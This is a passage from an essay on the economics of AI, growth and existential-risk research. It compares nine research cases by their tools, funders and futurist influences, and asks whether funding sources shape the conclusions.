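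Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016) explains why the foundation funded Hanson's research. It did not think his scenario was necessarily the most likely one, and it did not agree with everything in *The Age of Em*. Hanson had planned the project before the foundation showed any interest, and although he would have turned to other research without the money, there is no sign that the grant changed his views.

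### The nine cases compared

Michael Kremer at MIT, Gordon at Northwestern and Martin Weitzman at Harvard did their work with no known tie to the Extropians, Silicon Valley or AI funders, but Kremer wrote about human population, Gordon mainly about past inventions and Weitzman about the climate. Nordhaus comes closest to independent work on AI. He worked at Yale, declared no financial conflict and took only the hypothesis from the futurists, using economists' own tools to study it.

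| Case | Where the tools came from | Where the authors worked, and who paid | What they took from futurists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's growth model, 1998 | Textbook growth theory | Berkeley; a health charity | Uploads and the expectation of falling wages, through his own *Extropy* article |
| Long-run growth | Malthus and growth theory (Kremer); curve fitting and statistics (Hanson, Roodman) | MIT and the National Science Foundation (Kremer); Berkeley (Hanson); Open Philanthropy (Roodman) | Nothing in Kremer's theory; Roodman worked for a funder concerned about AI |
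| The 2008 debate | Economics of innovation (Hanson); evolution and computer science (Yudkowsky) | George Mason (Hanson); an institute that relied on donors (Yudkowsky) | The whole question of a local takeoff |
| Prediction markets and forecasts | Hayek, scoring rules and bond pricing | Silicon Valley, later George Mason (Hanson); Stanford, MIT and Oxford (Chow and colleagues) | An early audience for idea futures; later, questions about AI timelines |
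| Stagnation | Productivity and income statistics | Northwestern (Gordon); George Mason (Cowen); Harvard (Summers); mostly Stanford (Bloom and colleagues) | Nothing in Gordon's case; encouragement from Thiel in Cowen's |
| Nordhaus's tests | Baumol's cost disease and growth theory | Yale; no declared conflict | A hypothesis to test |
| The 2017 conference | Growth theory and models of tasks | Universities; Sloan and Canadian sponsors | A hypothesis to test |
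| Growth models since 2020 | The same, with new estimates | Open Philanthropy (Davidson); Oxford, then Stanford (Trammell); Stanford (Jones and Tonetti); MIT (Acemoglu) | Much of the interest in explosive growth; little in Acemoglu's forecast |
| Existential risk | Cost-benefit analysis and the value of a life | Stanford (Jones); Oxford and Stanford (Trammell); Harvard (Weitzman) | The term itself and the probabilities; nothing in Weitzman's theorem |

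The second column is much more uniform than the other two. In nearly every case the economists used tools that any graduate student in economics could learn. The links to Silicon Valley are mostly in the choice of subject, the funding and, for existential risk, the numbers used in the model.

### Does it matter who asked?

The usual objection to examining these ties is that an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. That is clearly true of the mathematics. Trammell found a mistake in the proof that Aghion and colleagues published in 2019, and it would be a mistake no matter who had funded their work or his. Anyone can rearrange Hanson's equations to check whether they give 45%.

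Critics can reply that funding shapes which questions people ask, and Open Philanthropy's account of its grant to Hanson supports them. If a foundation pays three economists to study explosive growth instead of something else, the literature gains three papers and explosive growth looks like a more serious prospect. But the extra papers show only that the foundation was interested, unless their findings provide evidence about growth. Donors may also affect who enters the field, since an economist who thinks the question is silly is unlikely to apply for money to study it.

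This reply is strongest where the answer depends on judgement. Davidson had to decide how to weight three different views of economic history, and Jones had to choose a probability of extinction. Someone who has spent years among people worried about AI may honestly choose differently from someone who has not. The mathematics can't correct for that, but outsiders can put their own numbers into the same model, as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did with Acemoglu's formula.

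The evidence that donors determine researchers' conclusions is weaker, since Open Philanthropy has funded work with less alarming results. It supported Hanson, who doubted the sudden takeoff that worried many of its other grantees. It also funds the Forecasting Research Institute, which published the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk and the economists' modest growth forecasts.
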